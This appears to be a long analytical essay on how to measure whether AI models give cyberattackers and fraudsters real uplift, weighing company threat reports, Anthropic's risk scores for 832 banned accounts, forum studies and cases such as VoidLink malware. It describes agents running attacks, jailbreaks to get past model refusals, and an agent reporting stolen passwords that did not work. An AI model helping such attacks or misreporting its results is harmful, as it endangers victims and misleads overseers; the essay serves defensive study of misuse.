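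Flossman also said that the models had refused clearly malicious requests. When a model refuses, its developer will find little uplift even if the model could have helped more, so OpenAI's conclusion partly reflects its safeguards. That conclusion is also more than a year old, and OpenAI's October 2026 report does not include a newer one on hacking because it covers only propaganda.

That propaganda report does illustrate what an organised actor can do without AI. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), a news story in The Record, describes Russian operatives who used ChatGPT to help run a fake research centre and to forge leaked documents. However, much of the centre's published work appeared to be original research by people recruited in Latin America, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. An organisation that can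 hire people has a realistic alternative to AI for much of its writing and research, which a lone operator may not have.

Google's conclusions changed between November 2025 and May 2026. In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains and were deploying malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while running. In February, Google again emphasised productivity gains, in scouting targets, deceiving people and writing malware. By May, it was describing attackers' use of AI as industrial in scale. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) adds that Google's analysts had, for the first time, identified a criminal exploiting a previously unknown flaw with an attack that they believed AI had helped develop.

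In its September 2026 findings, Google described attackers who used agents to take over a cloud system and then plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords. The whole operation took less than six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. SecurityWeek presented the findings under the headline *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026), where "lesser-resourced" refers to money and staff, not to skill.

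In November 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers' use of agents had crossed "a significant threshold". The agents were studying software updates, working out which flaw each update repaired and building attacks on systems that had not yet installed it. *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (Mancini, 2026), a story in The Hill, reported that Google said this happened without human involvement. But Google also said the threat was at a stage where AI carries out several parts of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Both statements can be true if agents build the attack by themselves and a person decides how to use it. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said the attacks used no "groundbreaking methods" but exploited unrepaired flaws much faster and on a larger scale.

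Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2026) similarly finds that sophisticated capabilities are getting cheaper and attacks are taking less time. In Microsoft's view, a mature criminal market in stolen passwords, malware and access to hacked networks has already lowered the barriers to entry, and AI is likely to add to this trend.

| Company and date | Conclusion about capability | What it compares with |
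| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | No new tactics and no novel offensive capabilities | Methods that attackers already used |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Small groups can do what used to take skilled teams | The people and knowledge needed a year earlier |
| Microsoft, October 2026 | Sophisticated capabilities cost less and attacks take less time | Mainly the previous year |
| Google, November 2026 | Agents carry out several stages of an attack, with familiar methods | Slower attacks that rely on manual work |

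None of these baselines shows what the same attacker would have done without AI. Comparisons with an earlier year also reflect other changes since then, such as better free hacking tools and a larger criminal market. If attacks became twice as fast over a year, AI might account for nearly all of the speedup or only part of it.

The companies also have different evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly start from accounts on their own services, while Google's May 2026 report also drew on Mandiant, its business that investigates breaches for victims. Mandiant's investigators can study an attack regardless of which model the attacker used, but they rarely have the prompts. They may have to infer from the code that AI wrote it, which makes it even harder to judge what the attacker could have done without AI.

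## What do risk scores across hundreds of banned accounts measure?

Published cases are unusual, so even a well-documented one reveals little about attackers in general. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who work at Anthropic, scored the risk of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They think this suggests that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations more easily. That is a claim about uplift, and whether the scores support it depends on how they are assigned.

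### How an account becomes a number

Guru and colleagues started from a written summary of what each account had done. They extracted the attack methods from each summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a database of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK sorts these methods into tactics, which are aims such as getting into a network, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those aims. Phishing, for example, is a technique for getting into a network.

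The accounts produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 different techniques. The average of about 17 observations per account is close to the median of 16 different techniques per account, so an observation is probably one technique noted once for one account. If so, the observations don't record repeated attempts, and somebody who asked for working malware 40 times and never got it would look the same as somebody who got it at the first attempt.

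Each account also received an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) between 0 and 100, which is the sum of three parts.

| Part | Points | What raises it | Who or what grades it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical sophistication, intelligence about the actor, attempts to avoid detection | Claude grades technical sophistication; other graders not specified |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model capable of the harm requested; use through an API (a direct connection for software) or Claude Code | Not specified |
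| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential harm | Safety classifiers and human investigators |

"Vulnerability" here refers to the risk that the model and its interface add, not to weaknesses in the victim's network.

Claude grades technical sophistication from the account's prompts and use of tools. The grade combines the operator's skill, the expertise the work requires, how customized the tools are and how deep the capabilities go. Of these, only the operator's skill concerns what the person could do without AI. As on the STIX scale, a beginner could therefore get credit for a tool that Claude built.

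Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them will fail. Guru and colleagues add them instead, so that an account can still score highly when one is missing or unclear. They give the example of an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. Another example is a criminal who has built working malware but has no known victims. Multiplication would give both a score of zero, although a defender would want to know about both. The scores therefore measure "how concerning an AI-involved misuse case is", and the authors acknowledge that they do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

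### What the 832 accounts were doing

Most of the attackers used Claude to prepare. Two-thirds of them (560) used it to write malware, and 84% used it to avoid detection. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which is moving from one machine to another inside a network they have already entered. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique predicted a high score as well.

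The signs that analysts usually rely on were much weaker predictors. The number of techniques an account used correlated with its score at only 0.27. Anthropic's shorter post about the study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. Claude's grade for technical sophistication correlated with the rest of the score at 0.28. Guru and colleagues conclude that skill is a weak predictor of how much uplift a model might give an attacker.

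### What Verizon found in the same data

Anthropic gave the first 11 months of the data, covering 793 accounts, to Verizon, a telecommunications company that publishes an annual study of data breaches. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) states that fewer than 1% of these accounts were rated high or critical. The rise from 33% to 56% must therefore come mostly from medium-risk accounts replacing low-risk ones.

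Verizon also checked how rare the attackers' techniques were by counting the malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue that already used each one. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly automating and scaling up methods that defenders already knew how to detect.

This count is the closest thing in the data to a baseline, because when 55 existing programs perform the same function, an attacker might have found it elsewhere. But the catalogue includes malware that state groups keep to themselves, and a beginner may not be able to use the tools that are available.

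Verizon also compared what attackers asked Claude for with what happened to victims. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, yet its share of breaches stayed at 16%. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. That is plausible, but phishing breaches could have kept the same share by growing as fast as other kinds. The breach data also end in October 2025, four months before the account data.

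Exploiting software flaws made up another 32% of these techniques, and its share of breaches did rise, from 20% to 31%. But Verizon also found that the median organisation had 16 actively exploited flaws to repair, up from 11 a year earlier, and that organisations fully repaired a smaller share of them. More unrepaired flaws could have increased these breaches even if attackers had gained nothing from AI.

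### Why a high score is not a measure of uplift

ARiES has no term for the harm an actor would have caused without AI, although Anthropic defines uplift by comparison with that harm. The impact part comes closest, because investigators assess consequences "attributable to AI's involvement". That wording implies a comparison with an alternative, which Guru and colleagues don't specify. The vulnerability part concerns what the model can contribute, which is closer to Pearl's probability of sufficiency than to his probability of necessity.

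Suppose that Carl, the beginner who broke into a retailer's server, has a rival called Dora, who has been breaking into servers for ten years. Both use Claude Code to get into the same server and do the same damage. With invented figures, their scores might look like this:

| | Carl | Dora |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | 18 | 27 |
| Vulnerability | 30 | 30 |
| Impact | 20 | 20 |
| ARiES score | 68 | 77 |
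| Chance of getting in without AI | 5% | 90% |

Dora scores higher because her skill adds to the threat part of the score, although she needed Claude much less. This order makes sense for a defender, who has more to fear from Dora, but a ranking by uplift would reverse it.

Guru and colleagues partly address this by checking for circularity. When they removed technical sophistication from the score, the top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.96 across all 832 accounts (1 would mean an identical order). Skill therefore has little influence on the ranking. But without technical sophistication in the score, Carl and Dora would at best tie, and the score wouldn't distinguish the person who needed Claude from the one who didn't.

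The 0.96 correlation shows that Claude's sophistication grades have little effect on the ranking, but not whether they are accurate. If the grades varied a third as much as the rest of the score, removing them would leave a correlation of about 0.95 even if Claude had assigned them at random.

The accuracy of Claude's grades matters more for the correlation of 0.28 between skill and danger. Guru and colleagues take the low correlation as a sign that AI has weakened the link, but inaccurate grades would also lower it. If half of the variation in the grades were error, the true correlation would be about 0.40. Guru and colleagues don't report testing the grades on people whose skill was known. They also have no figure from before attackers had AI, so the link may always have been this weak.

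The result for lateral movement may be partly circular, and the check doesn't address this. Guru and colleagues list lateral movement among the activities that "carry the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If using the technique adds points, accounts that use it will score higher no matter who runs them. Even without such a weight, working inside a victim's network would tend to raise the impact part of the score.

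The study's most relevant claim about uplift is that more low- and mid-skill attackers used Claude for live operations in the second half of the year. This would be substantial evidence if beginners were getting through networks they couldn't have handled before, but Guru and colleagues don't say how many of these attackers there were or how often they succeeded. Verizon also describes the recorded techniques as ones that attackers "researched or used", so some may not have been used at all. The FortiGate attacker asked for help with live operations and still largely failed.

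Outside readers have still treated the scores as a finding about attackers' ability. In its shorter post, Anthropic described evidence "consistent with" AI helping to raise attackers' threat level. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), reported this as evidence consistent with "meaningful capability uplift". The mistake is understandable, since Guru and colleagues use the word "uplift" when they discuss what predicts the score.

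### Why the share of riskier accounts rose

The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. If the accounts were split evenly between the two halves of the year, the difference would be nearly seven standard errors. But a modest change in scores could have caused the rise if many accounts were close to the line between low and medium risk. For example, if the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about six points would raise the share of accounts above that line from 33% to 56%.

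Better detection may account for some of the rise, as Guru and colleagues accept. Verizon lists the number of detection hits among the signals behind the risk rating, so a new classifier could raise an account's score even if its user's behavior didn't change.

A change in interface could have the same effect, because accounts get the most interface points for using the API or Claude Code. Guru and colleagues say the interface doesn't affect an account's risk, because accounts limited to chat, the API or coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. But chat users get fewer interface points, so if their totals are similar, either those points are too few to matter or chat users score higher on something else. Recalculating the scores without the interface points would settle this, but Guru and colleagues report such a check only for sophistication.

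Stronger models could also raise the vulnerability part of the score, even if attackers kept making the same requests. That increase would reflect a real change in what Claude could do for them, but not necessarily in what they could do without it.

Guru and colleagues also chose accounts with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK. Coding agents leave fuller logs than chats, which may help explain why 80% of the attackers in the study used Claude Code. If the mix of accounts that met this standard changed during the year, the average score could have changed as a result.

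The best evidence that attackers' behaviour really changed is what they asked Claude to do. Using Claude to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, and using it to automate data theft rose by 6.2%. Using it to develop malware and other tools fell by 12%, and using it for phishing fell by 8.6%. Better detection of activity inside networks could explain some of this, but a real shift towards live operations is at least as plausible.

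The shift was small, however. Guru and colleagues also report that the most common techniques changed little and that the median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves of the year. The share of riskier accounts grew by two-thirds, so something other than the choice of techniques probably explains much of the increase.

### What the score can track

ARiES is a sensible way to decide which accounts investigators should look at first, as its designers intended. The technique counts are useful even without the score because they show which stages of an attack people bring to Claude. Neither the score nor the counts can show whether the number of attackers using AI is growing, as Guru and colleagues say it is. They selected the 832 accounts for their detail, and those accounts are a tiny part of the company's enforcement. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports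 1.45 million accounts banned for all reasons in the second half of 2025.

The score could track changes in how concerning misuse of Claude is if the grading model, the classifiers and the rule for choosing accounts stayed the same. Anthropic could test the rise from 33% to 56% by rescoring the early accounts with the system it used at the end of the year. If many of them moved up to medium, the rise would come from a change in how Anthropic measured risk.

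Later comparisons will also have to allow for changes in ATT&CK. Guru and colleagues used version 18 and complained that it had no category for agents that carry out a series of attack stages by themselves. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 19, released in April, split the study's largest tactic, avoiding defences, in two. In October, MITRE added techniques that involve AI. A study that uses the new version may find more AI-driven attacks partly because ATT&CK now has names for them, so a fair comparison would require mapping the original 832 accounts again.

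## Which misuse never appears in the published cases?

The 832 accounts that Anthropic scored had come to the company's attention, but many people who misuse AI never do. For a case to become public, the person has to choose a model whose provider watches for misuse, get some help from it and attract suspicion. Investigators then have to examine the account and confirm what happened, and the company has to decide to publish. The people who drop out at each stage differ from those who remain, and this selection bias can make AI seem more or less important to attackers than it is.

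### From choosing a model to publishing a case

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company has a log of it. Mishcon de Reya, commenting on the 832 accounts, warned that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid monitoring. There is some evidence that skilled people do this. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of models without the usual safety restrictions, collected 16,106 listings from three criminal forums and found 32 about such models. Twenty of these advertised ready-made applications, but in the other 12, users who knew language models well explained how to build a local one. If skilled attackers move to local models, the attackers providers see are less skilled than attackers overall, and AI looks more like a tool for beginners than it is.

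Beginners can also be missing from the published cases, because someone who buys a finished attack kit doesn't need an account with an AI company. Occasionally, a company's logs include people who did not choose to use its models. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days. One customer, who probably had links to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. Anthropic could see this only because Moonshot had forwarded the requests.

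Refusals affect both what help people get and who gets it. A provider that blocks the most dangerous requests will find mostly milder help in its logs, as with the influenza researcher whom Anthropic's safeguards kept on weaker models, and this lowers apparent uplift. But the people who do get past refusals are probably more persistent or better at disguising what they want. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of cybercrime forums, reports that from late 2024 users struggled to find working jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), and that most worked for a week at best. A beginner who can't keep finding new ones may give up before getting any help worth investigating.

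Detection probably has the opposite effect on the mix of skills. Discussing biology, Anthropic says that overt malicious intent often indicates a less sophisticated actor, because more sophisticated ones make their requests look harmless. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions read like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception. Anthropic caught this operation but has presumably missed others that were equally discreet. It may also miss criminals who ask only for ordinary code. According to Hughes and colleagues, forum users who program with these models mostly want that kind of code.

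Once investigators have a suspect, they may find failures easier to confirm than successes. If the Yemeni group's rocket had flown, for example, the group might have had no reason to come back to Claude, and Anthropic might not have learned how the test went. Early bans also leave some outcomes unknown. Anthropic removed a French advertising agency's account after the agency's network had published at least 8,913 articles, most of which attracted little attention, and nobody knows how many readers the network would have had a year later. Both cases may understate what people could achieve with AI. Extortion has the opposite problem, because criminals who want a ransom have to tell the victim what they did.

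Companies also tend to publish unusual cases, and Anthropic warns that those in its September 2026 report aren't typical. Someone who asked for malware, got broken code and gave up is unlikely to appear in such a report. Hughes and colleagues add that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major development. But an AI company may be reluctant to publicise serious harm done with its own product, so commercial interests could lead companies to understate misuse as well as exaggerate it.

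### A thousand misusers

Suppose that 1,000 people misuse a model, of whom 800 are unskilled and 200 are skilled. The company detects 30% of the unskilled people and 5% of the skilled ones. It then publishes only the cases in which somebody achieved something notable, which here means 5% of the unskilled people it detected and half of the skilled ones. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Unskilled | Skilled | Unskilled share |
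| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone who misuses the model | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Detected | 240 | 10 | 96% |
| Published | 12 | 5 | 71% |

Investigators who look at everyone they have caught will think that nearly all misusers are unskilled. The published cases look more evenly split between skilled and unskilled people, but they are much more misleading about what unskilled people achieve. All 12 unskilled people in them did something notable, while the company caught 228 others who did not. A reader who sees only the published cases could easily conclude that the model turns beginners into capable attackers.

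Selecting surprising successes for publication also raises the share of cases in which investigators have misjudged the attacker's skill. Suppose investigators mistake two of the ten skilled people for beginners, and one of those two achieves something notable. Fewer than 1% of all 242 apparent beginners are skilled, but among the 13 with a notable success, one is, or about 8%. If only two real beginners had succeeded instead of 12, the share would be one in three. Published accounts of AI helping a beginner succeed are therefore less reliable when AI rarely helps beginners succeed.

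Detection can even make low skill appear linked to heavy AI use when the two are unrelated. Suppose 800 unskilled and 200 skilled people misuse a model, and half of each group use it heavily. Unskilled people state their aims openly, so each extra prompt is another chance to catch them, and the company detects 50% of the heavy users among them but only 10% of the light users. Skilled people disguise every request equally well, so the company detects 5% of them however much they use the model. It catches 200 heavy and 40 light users among the unskilled, and five of each among the skilled. Heavy users therefore make up 83% of the unskilled people caught but 50% of the skilled ones. An analyst would conclude from these cases that unskilled attackers use AI more heavily, although the two groups use it equally.

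Statisticians call this collider bias, and it can also run in the opposite direction. Anthropic says that sophisticated actors' requests may look harmless one at a time but show warning signs when investigators analyse them together. If so, the company may catch skilled people mainly after long use. If nine of the ten skilled people it caught were heavy users, heavy use would appear slightly more common among the skilled. Nobody can say which way to correct the data without knowing how detection works for each group.

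### Counts without a total

In this example, the company knows that 12 unskilled people achieved something notable, but not how many tried. Dividing 12 by the 240 it detected gives a success rate of 5%. The true rate could be anywhere from 1.5% (12 in 800), if none of the 560 it missed succeeded, to 71.5% (572 in 800), if all of them did. The rate of uplift is even harder to work out, because some of the people who succeeded would have managed without the model.

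Totals of banned accounts do not show how much misuse is missing from the published cases. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025. The total rose to 1.45 million in the second half and, according to Anthropic (2026), to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many. These figures cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic offers no service, without a breakdown. They also count accounts rather than people, and Moonshot alone used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to relay its customers' requests. Misuse may have grown eightfold in half a year, but Anthropic may also have had more users, caught a larger share of violators or banned larger networks of fake accounts.

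The same problem affects trends in published cases. If a company describes 17 cases one year and 34 the next, misuse may have doubled. It may also have stayed the same while the company detected twice the share of it or lowered its standard for calling a case notable.

Anthropic came closer to a proper denominator when it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in countries it regards as adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because the review started from institutions instead of alarming prompts, its findings were much less dramatic than Anthropic's five published biology cases. But it covered only people Anthropic could link to those institutions, and the company doesn't say how many of the roughly 35 efforts had worrying uses or how much Claude contributed to them.

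### What criminals tell one another

Cybercrime forums offer evidence that doesn't depend on an AI company detecting the misuse. Hughes and colleagues searched for AI-related terms in CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts held by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, and found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025. Two researchers then analysed 3,203 of these closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

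Hughes and colleagues found little sign that AI had helped beginners into cybercrime. People who could already program saved time on routine coding, but beginners got less from AI than from the ready-made scripts on the forums. Several users said you need to understand code to notice when the model has broken it. The clearest changes were in fraud and moneymaking schemes that already depended on automation, such as running social media bots and filling websites with articles to attract advertising. They found no credible account of anyone using a model to find a new software flaw, although Anthropic's published cases include two operations that did so with Claude.

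Both findings can be correct, because they concern different people. A state-linked espionage team has no reason to describe its methods on an open forum. Hughes and colleagues accept that their data exclude closed groups and that people who use AI effectively may keep quiet about it. They argue, however, that a working method would earn its owner money and status, so guides and tools should have appeared for sale. This is a good argument about methods that many people could use, since somebody would probably have tried to sell them, but it is weaker for an attacker who would lose an advantage by sharing one.

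The study also shows how a classifier can distort a sample. The researchers chose some threads at random, some by topic and some by using a language model to find discussions of AI-assisted coding and hacking. About 80% of the threads found with the model were relevant, and they were longer and more detailed than the others. But the researchers concluded that these threads alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture, because they came from a small set of discussions about AI coding and missed more common uses. An AI company that finds its cases with a classifier faces the same risk, and it can't easily compare those cases with a random sample of criminals.

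Hughes and colleagues extended their data to 10 July 2026 and found that forum users had widely adopted Claude for coding from January onwards, as programmers elsewhere had. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results. The language model selected 548 of the 575 threads in this later sample, so the sample probably exaggerates how much forum users talk about AI coding. But that bias should also have made successful beginners easier to find, which makes their absence more telling. The data can't show whether models released since July have helped beginners.

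Two other forum studies also found more interest than success, or little discussion of AI. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) analysed more than 160 conversations from a commercial threat intelligence platform. According to Hughes and colleagues, the participants mostly tried to jailbreak or adopt mainstream tools and had very little success with models sold specifically for crime.

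For *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark web forum, for 32 expressions related to AI. Only 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.30%, contained one. The monthly number rose about twentyfold after the release of ChatGPT, from 1.4 to 29.1, so a chart of mentions alone would make AI seem much more prominent in these communities than it was. The hacking community accounted for 62% of the 1,102 posts and comments, while the community on bank attacks had three and the one on money laundering had five.

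But the share of posts that mention AI doesn't measure the share of crimes that involve it. Fraudsters may use AI without mentioning it, and many who mention it may only be repeating the news. Also, just 8.8% of users wrote 48.4% of the forum's content. Sundriyal and colleagues suspect that much of the forgery and bank fraud business moves to private messages, which they couldn't see. The near-absence of AI from forum discussions of these frauds is therefore only weak evidence that the people who commit them don't use it.

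Security companies provide a third kind of evidence, because they start from the attack, but they too can miss AI use. In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), researchers say that many early AI-assisted attacks contain basic mistakes, such as exposed servers and prompts left inside the malware. AWS learned about the FortiGate attacker from a server that anyone could open. Attackers who avoid these mistakes may use AI just as much without anyone recognising it, so these cases probably also over-represent careless attackers.

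### What a single case can establish

Despite these filters, a well-documented case can show that something is possible. If one person of modest skill used AI to break into more than 600 firewalls, then such a person can do it, however unusual that person was and however AWS found them. One beginner who carried out a certain attack with AI is enough to refute the claim that no beginner could, no matter how many others failed. But researchers need good evidence that the person was a beginner and that the attack worked, especially if they searched thousands of accounts to find the case.

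Claims about what a case makes possible also need care. Axios describes JadePuffer, an attack discovered by the security company Sysdig, in which an AI agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and carried on. This is evidence of what the agent could do, but Crystal Morin of Sysdig went further and made a prediction about other people. She told Axios that someone with "no ransomware skills whatsoever" could potentially run the same kind of operation. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, noticed that the model may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and that the attack had not encrypted the victim's data in a way that allowed recovery. Someone without ransomware skills might not have noticed either problem, and might never have received any money.

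Claims about how often AI helps attackers need different evidence from claims that it can help them, and the forum studies can't disprove the second kind. Hughes and colleagues found no evidence of major disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime up to mid-2026, but they acknowledged a few widely reported attacks that used AI. Which kind of claim matters more depends on the harm. A bank deciding how many fraud investigators to hire needs to know how often AI makes fraudsters more successful. A government worried about an engineered pandemic may have reason to act on one convincing case, because a single success could start a pandemic.

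## How can an investigator credit the wrong person or the wrong tool?

Investigators can misjudge even a well-documented case if they are wrong about who or what did the work. Suppose that Carl, the beginner, shares an account with Dora, who is far more experienced. In the first week Carl asks where to paste a script, and in the fourth Dora corrects the model's mistakes. An investigator who thinks the account belongs to one person will conclude that a beginner became an expert in a month, and may credit the model for the improvement.

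Four mistakes of this kind can distort an estimate of skill, and each can make uplift look larger or smaller than it was.

| Mistake | How it can inflate uplift | How it can hide uplift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treating an account as one person | An expert's work follows a beginner's and looks like progress | An expert's messages make a beginner on the same account look competent |
| Treating a team as one operator | Several people's output looks like one person's output with AI | One member's expertise conceals the others' dependence on the model |
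| Crediting the wrong tool or person | The model gets credit for work by people, other software or another model | The operator gets credit for work that another model did |
| Reading a tool's quality as its maker's skill | A skilled attacker who uses crude tools looks like a beginner | A beginner with polished, AI-written tools looks like an expert |

### Shared and stolen access

Anthropic reports that the reseller's relay used for the orthopoxvirus grant application exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, but one customer produced the application in about an hour.

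Sharing an account also weakens the signs of skill that investigators look for. In the earlier invented example, 20% of dependent operators and 60% of competent ones offered a diagnosis when something broke, so a diagnosis tripled the odds of competence. If 12 dependent people share an account, the chance that at least one offers a diagnosis is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. With 12 competent people, it is almost 100%. A diagnosis somewhere in the shared log therefore multiplies the odds of competence by only about 1.07.

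Anthropic separated this customer's work from the rest but doesn't explain how. Even if it did so perfectly, that leaves one hour of work, and the customer may not have needed to correct anything in that time.

Someone who steals an access key mixes their work with the key owner's. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The French-speaking political hacker GTG-50029 rotated between stolen keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners'. If an owner is a software company, an investigator may credit the hacker with its engineers' competent questions, which would hide uplift. An investigator who reads the log of only one key may also miss corrections that the hacker made while using another, and so underestimate how much the hacker contributed.

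One person can also spread work across many accounts. An Iranian malware developer used free accounts in 16 single-person organisations and divided projects into tasks that each looked like ordinary web development. Together, the tasks included a program for spying on people's computers.

An investigator can sometimes learn the most about attackers' skill from accounts that contain no misuse. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the Russian drone team, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. Those eight might show what the team understood about programming, although Claude helped with that work too.

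Working hours can help investigators tell one user from several. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes a US indictment of five Chinese army officers for hacking. The officers' control servers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. An account that is active around the clock might belong to several people. But agents make this test less reliable because they can run unattended. The espionage group in Changsha had agents that kept researching software flaws while their owners were away, so investigators need to know when people were typing, not just when the account was active.

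### Teams, gig workers and other models

An investigator who mistakes a team for one person can greatly overestimate how much AI increased the scale of an attack. AWS left open whether the FortiGate attacker was one person or a small group. If four people broke into the 600 firewalls, they averaged 150 each, so comparing all 600 with what one person could have done without AI would exaggerate the gain fourfold.

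Teams also share knowledge, which makes each member's skill hard to judge. The Changsha group saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, so each new session began with what the group had already learned. A less experienced member could have started a session and got expert results with a short prompt. An investigator might then credit the model with knowledge that a colleague had saved.

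The person using the chatbot may not know what the work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive research. If one of them had asked a chatbot naive questions about weapons, their real ignorance would have revealed little about what the programme could do.

The dating-app studio in China divided its work among Claude, other companies' models and hired people. Claude's personas made up about three-quarters of the profiles that users saw and accounted for roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The other profiles belonged to gig workers, who made live video calls and followed users on social media to convince them the apps were genuine. A smaller model from another company suggested three replies for workers to choose from, and an image-editing model made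 profile pictures.

Suppose a user suspects that one match is a bot, but decides to trust the app after a video call with another match, who is real. The user then pays to keep talking to the bot. Claude's log would contain the conversation the user paid for but not the call that persuaded the user to trust the app, so an investigator who read only that log would give Claude too much credit. An investigator who read only the gig workers' messages could mistake the fluent replies for the workers' own writing.

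The studio was already hiring people, so hiring more gig workers is a realistic baseline for judging what Claude added to the conversations. Claude's personas accounted for about 170,000 messages a day. If a worker could handle 500 a day (an invented figure), the studio would have needed about 340 more workers. On that comparison, Claude saved a lot of labour but didn't supply a skill that the studio couldn't have hired.

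Even the name of the model can be wrong. Anthropic found a group that sold discounted access to Claude but secretly gave its customers another model. DeepSeek and Moonshot both passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling them. Such substitutions could spoil a comparison between models. If Anthropic bans a hacker who then carries on with "DeepSeek", the hacker may seem never to have needed Claude, even though Claude is still answering some of the requests.

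A model can also get credit for work that nobody did, as when GTG-1002's agents reported passwords that didn't work.

### When a tool is a poor guide to its maker

TalkTalk, a British telecommunications company, described one of its 2015 breaches as "sophisticated and coordinated". Police investigating that year's breaches arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old. At least one of the breaches reportedly used a years-old method that basic security measures can block.

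Buchanan's Belfer Center paper, *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations*, discusses the case and argues that victims exaggerate attackers' skill to avoid blame and support insurance claims, while security companies do so to attract attention. If the same breach happened today and police found a chatbot on one of the teenagers' laptops, people might well conclude that AI had turned teenagers into sophisticated attackers, even though the attack was not sophisticated.

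Skilled attackers can also look less skilled than they are. Buchanan argues they have good reason to use the simplest tool that will work, because it saves money and makes them harder to identify. Researchers believe the Equation group, probably part of the US National Security Agency, used its most advanced way of hiding in hard drives only five times. An investigator who had seen only such a group's simpler tools might credit AI when the group next used an advanced one.

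### VoidLink: from several developers to one

In December 2025 the security company Check Point found unfamiliar malware for Linux, an operating system widely used in cloud computing. Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026), published on 13 January, described an unusually advanced framework with 37 add-on modules. It could hide itself, adapt to the security software it found and steal passwords for cloud services. Check Point credited its "developers" with a high level of expertise, including strong command of several programming languages and deep knowledge of operating systems. It inferred this from the malware itself, since it had seen no real infections and didn't know exactly who the developers were.

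A week later, Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) gave a different account. The malware's developer had left part of a server open to the public, exposing source code and plans. The researchers had watched the malware grow much faster than the plans scheduled. The plans divided more than 30 weeks of work among three teams, which at first suggested a large organisation. But the earliest plan was dated 27 November 2025, and a test report from 4 December recorded a working program of more than 88,000 lines.

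The exposed files included instructions for TRAE SOLO, an AI coding assistant. Check Point Research concluded that a model had produced the plan for three teams and then written almost all the code, probably for a single person.

To test this explanation, the researchers gave the leaked specifications to a model in the same programming environment. The model produced code similar to VoidLink's in structure and content. The experiment shows that a model could write such malware from detailed specifications. It doesn't show how much expertise a person needed to obtain the specifications, because the developer had given the assistant a small existing codebase and probably an initial design.

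Rid and Buchanan recommend comparing competing hypotheses, which helps to show what the VoidLink evidence can settle.

| Evidence | Team without AI | Team with AI | One developer with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polished code in several languages | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Plans for three teams | Expected | Expected | Plausible if a model wrote them |
| More than 88,000 lines in about a week | Very unlikely | Plausible | Plausible |
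| Instructions for an AI assistant | Very unlikely | Expected | Expected |

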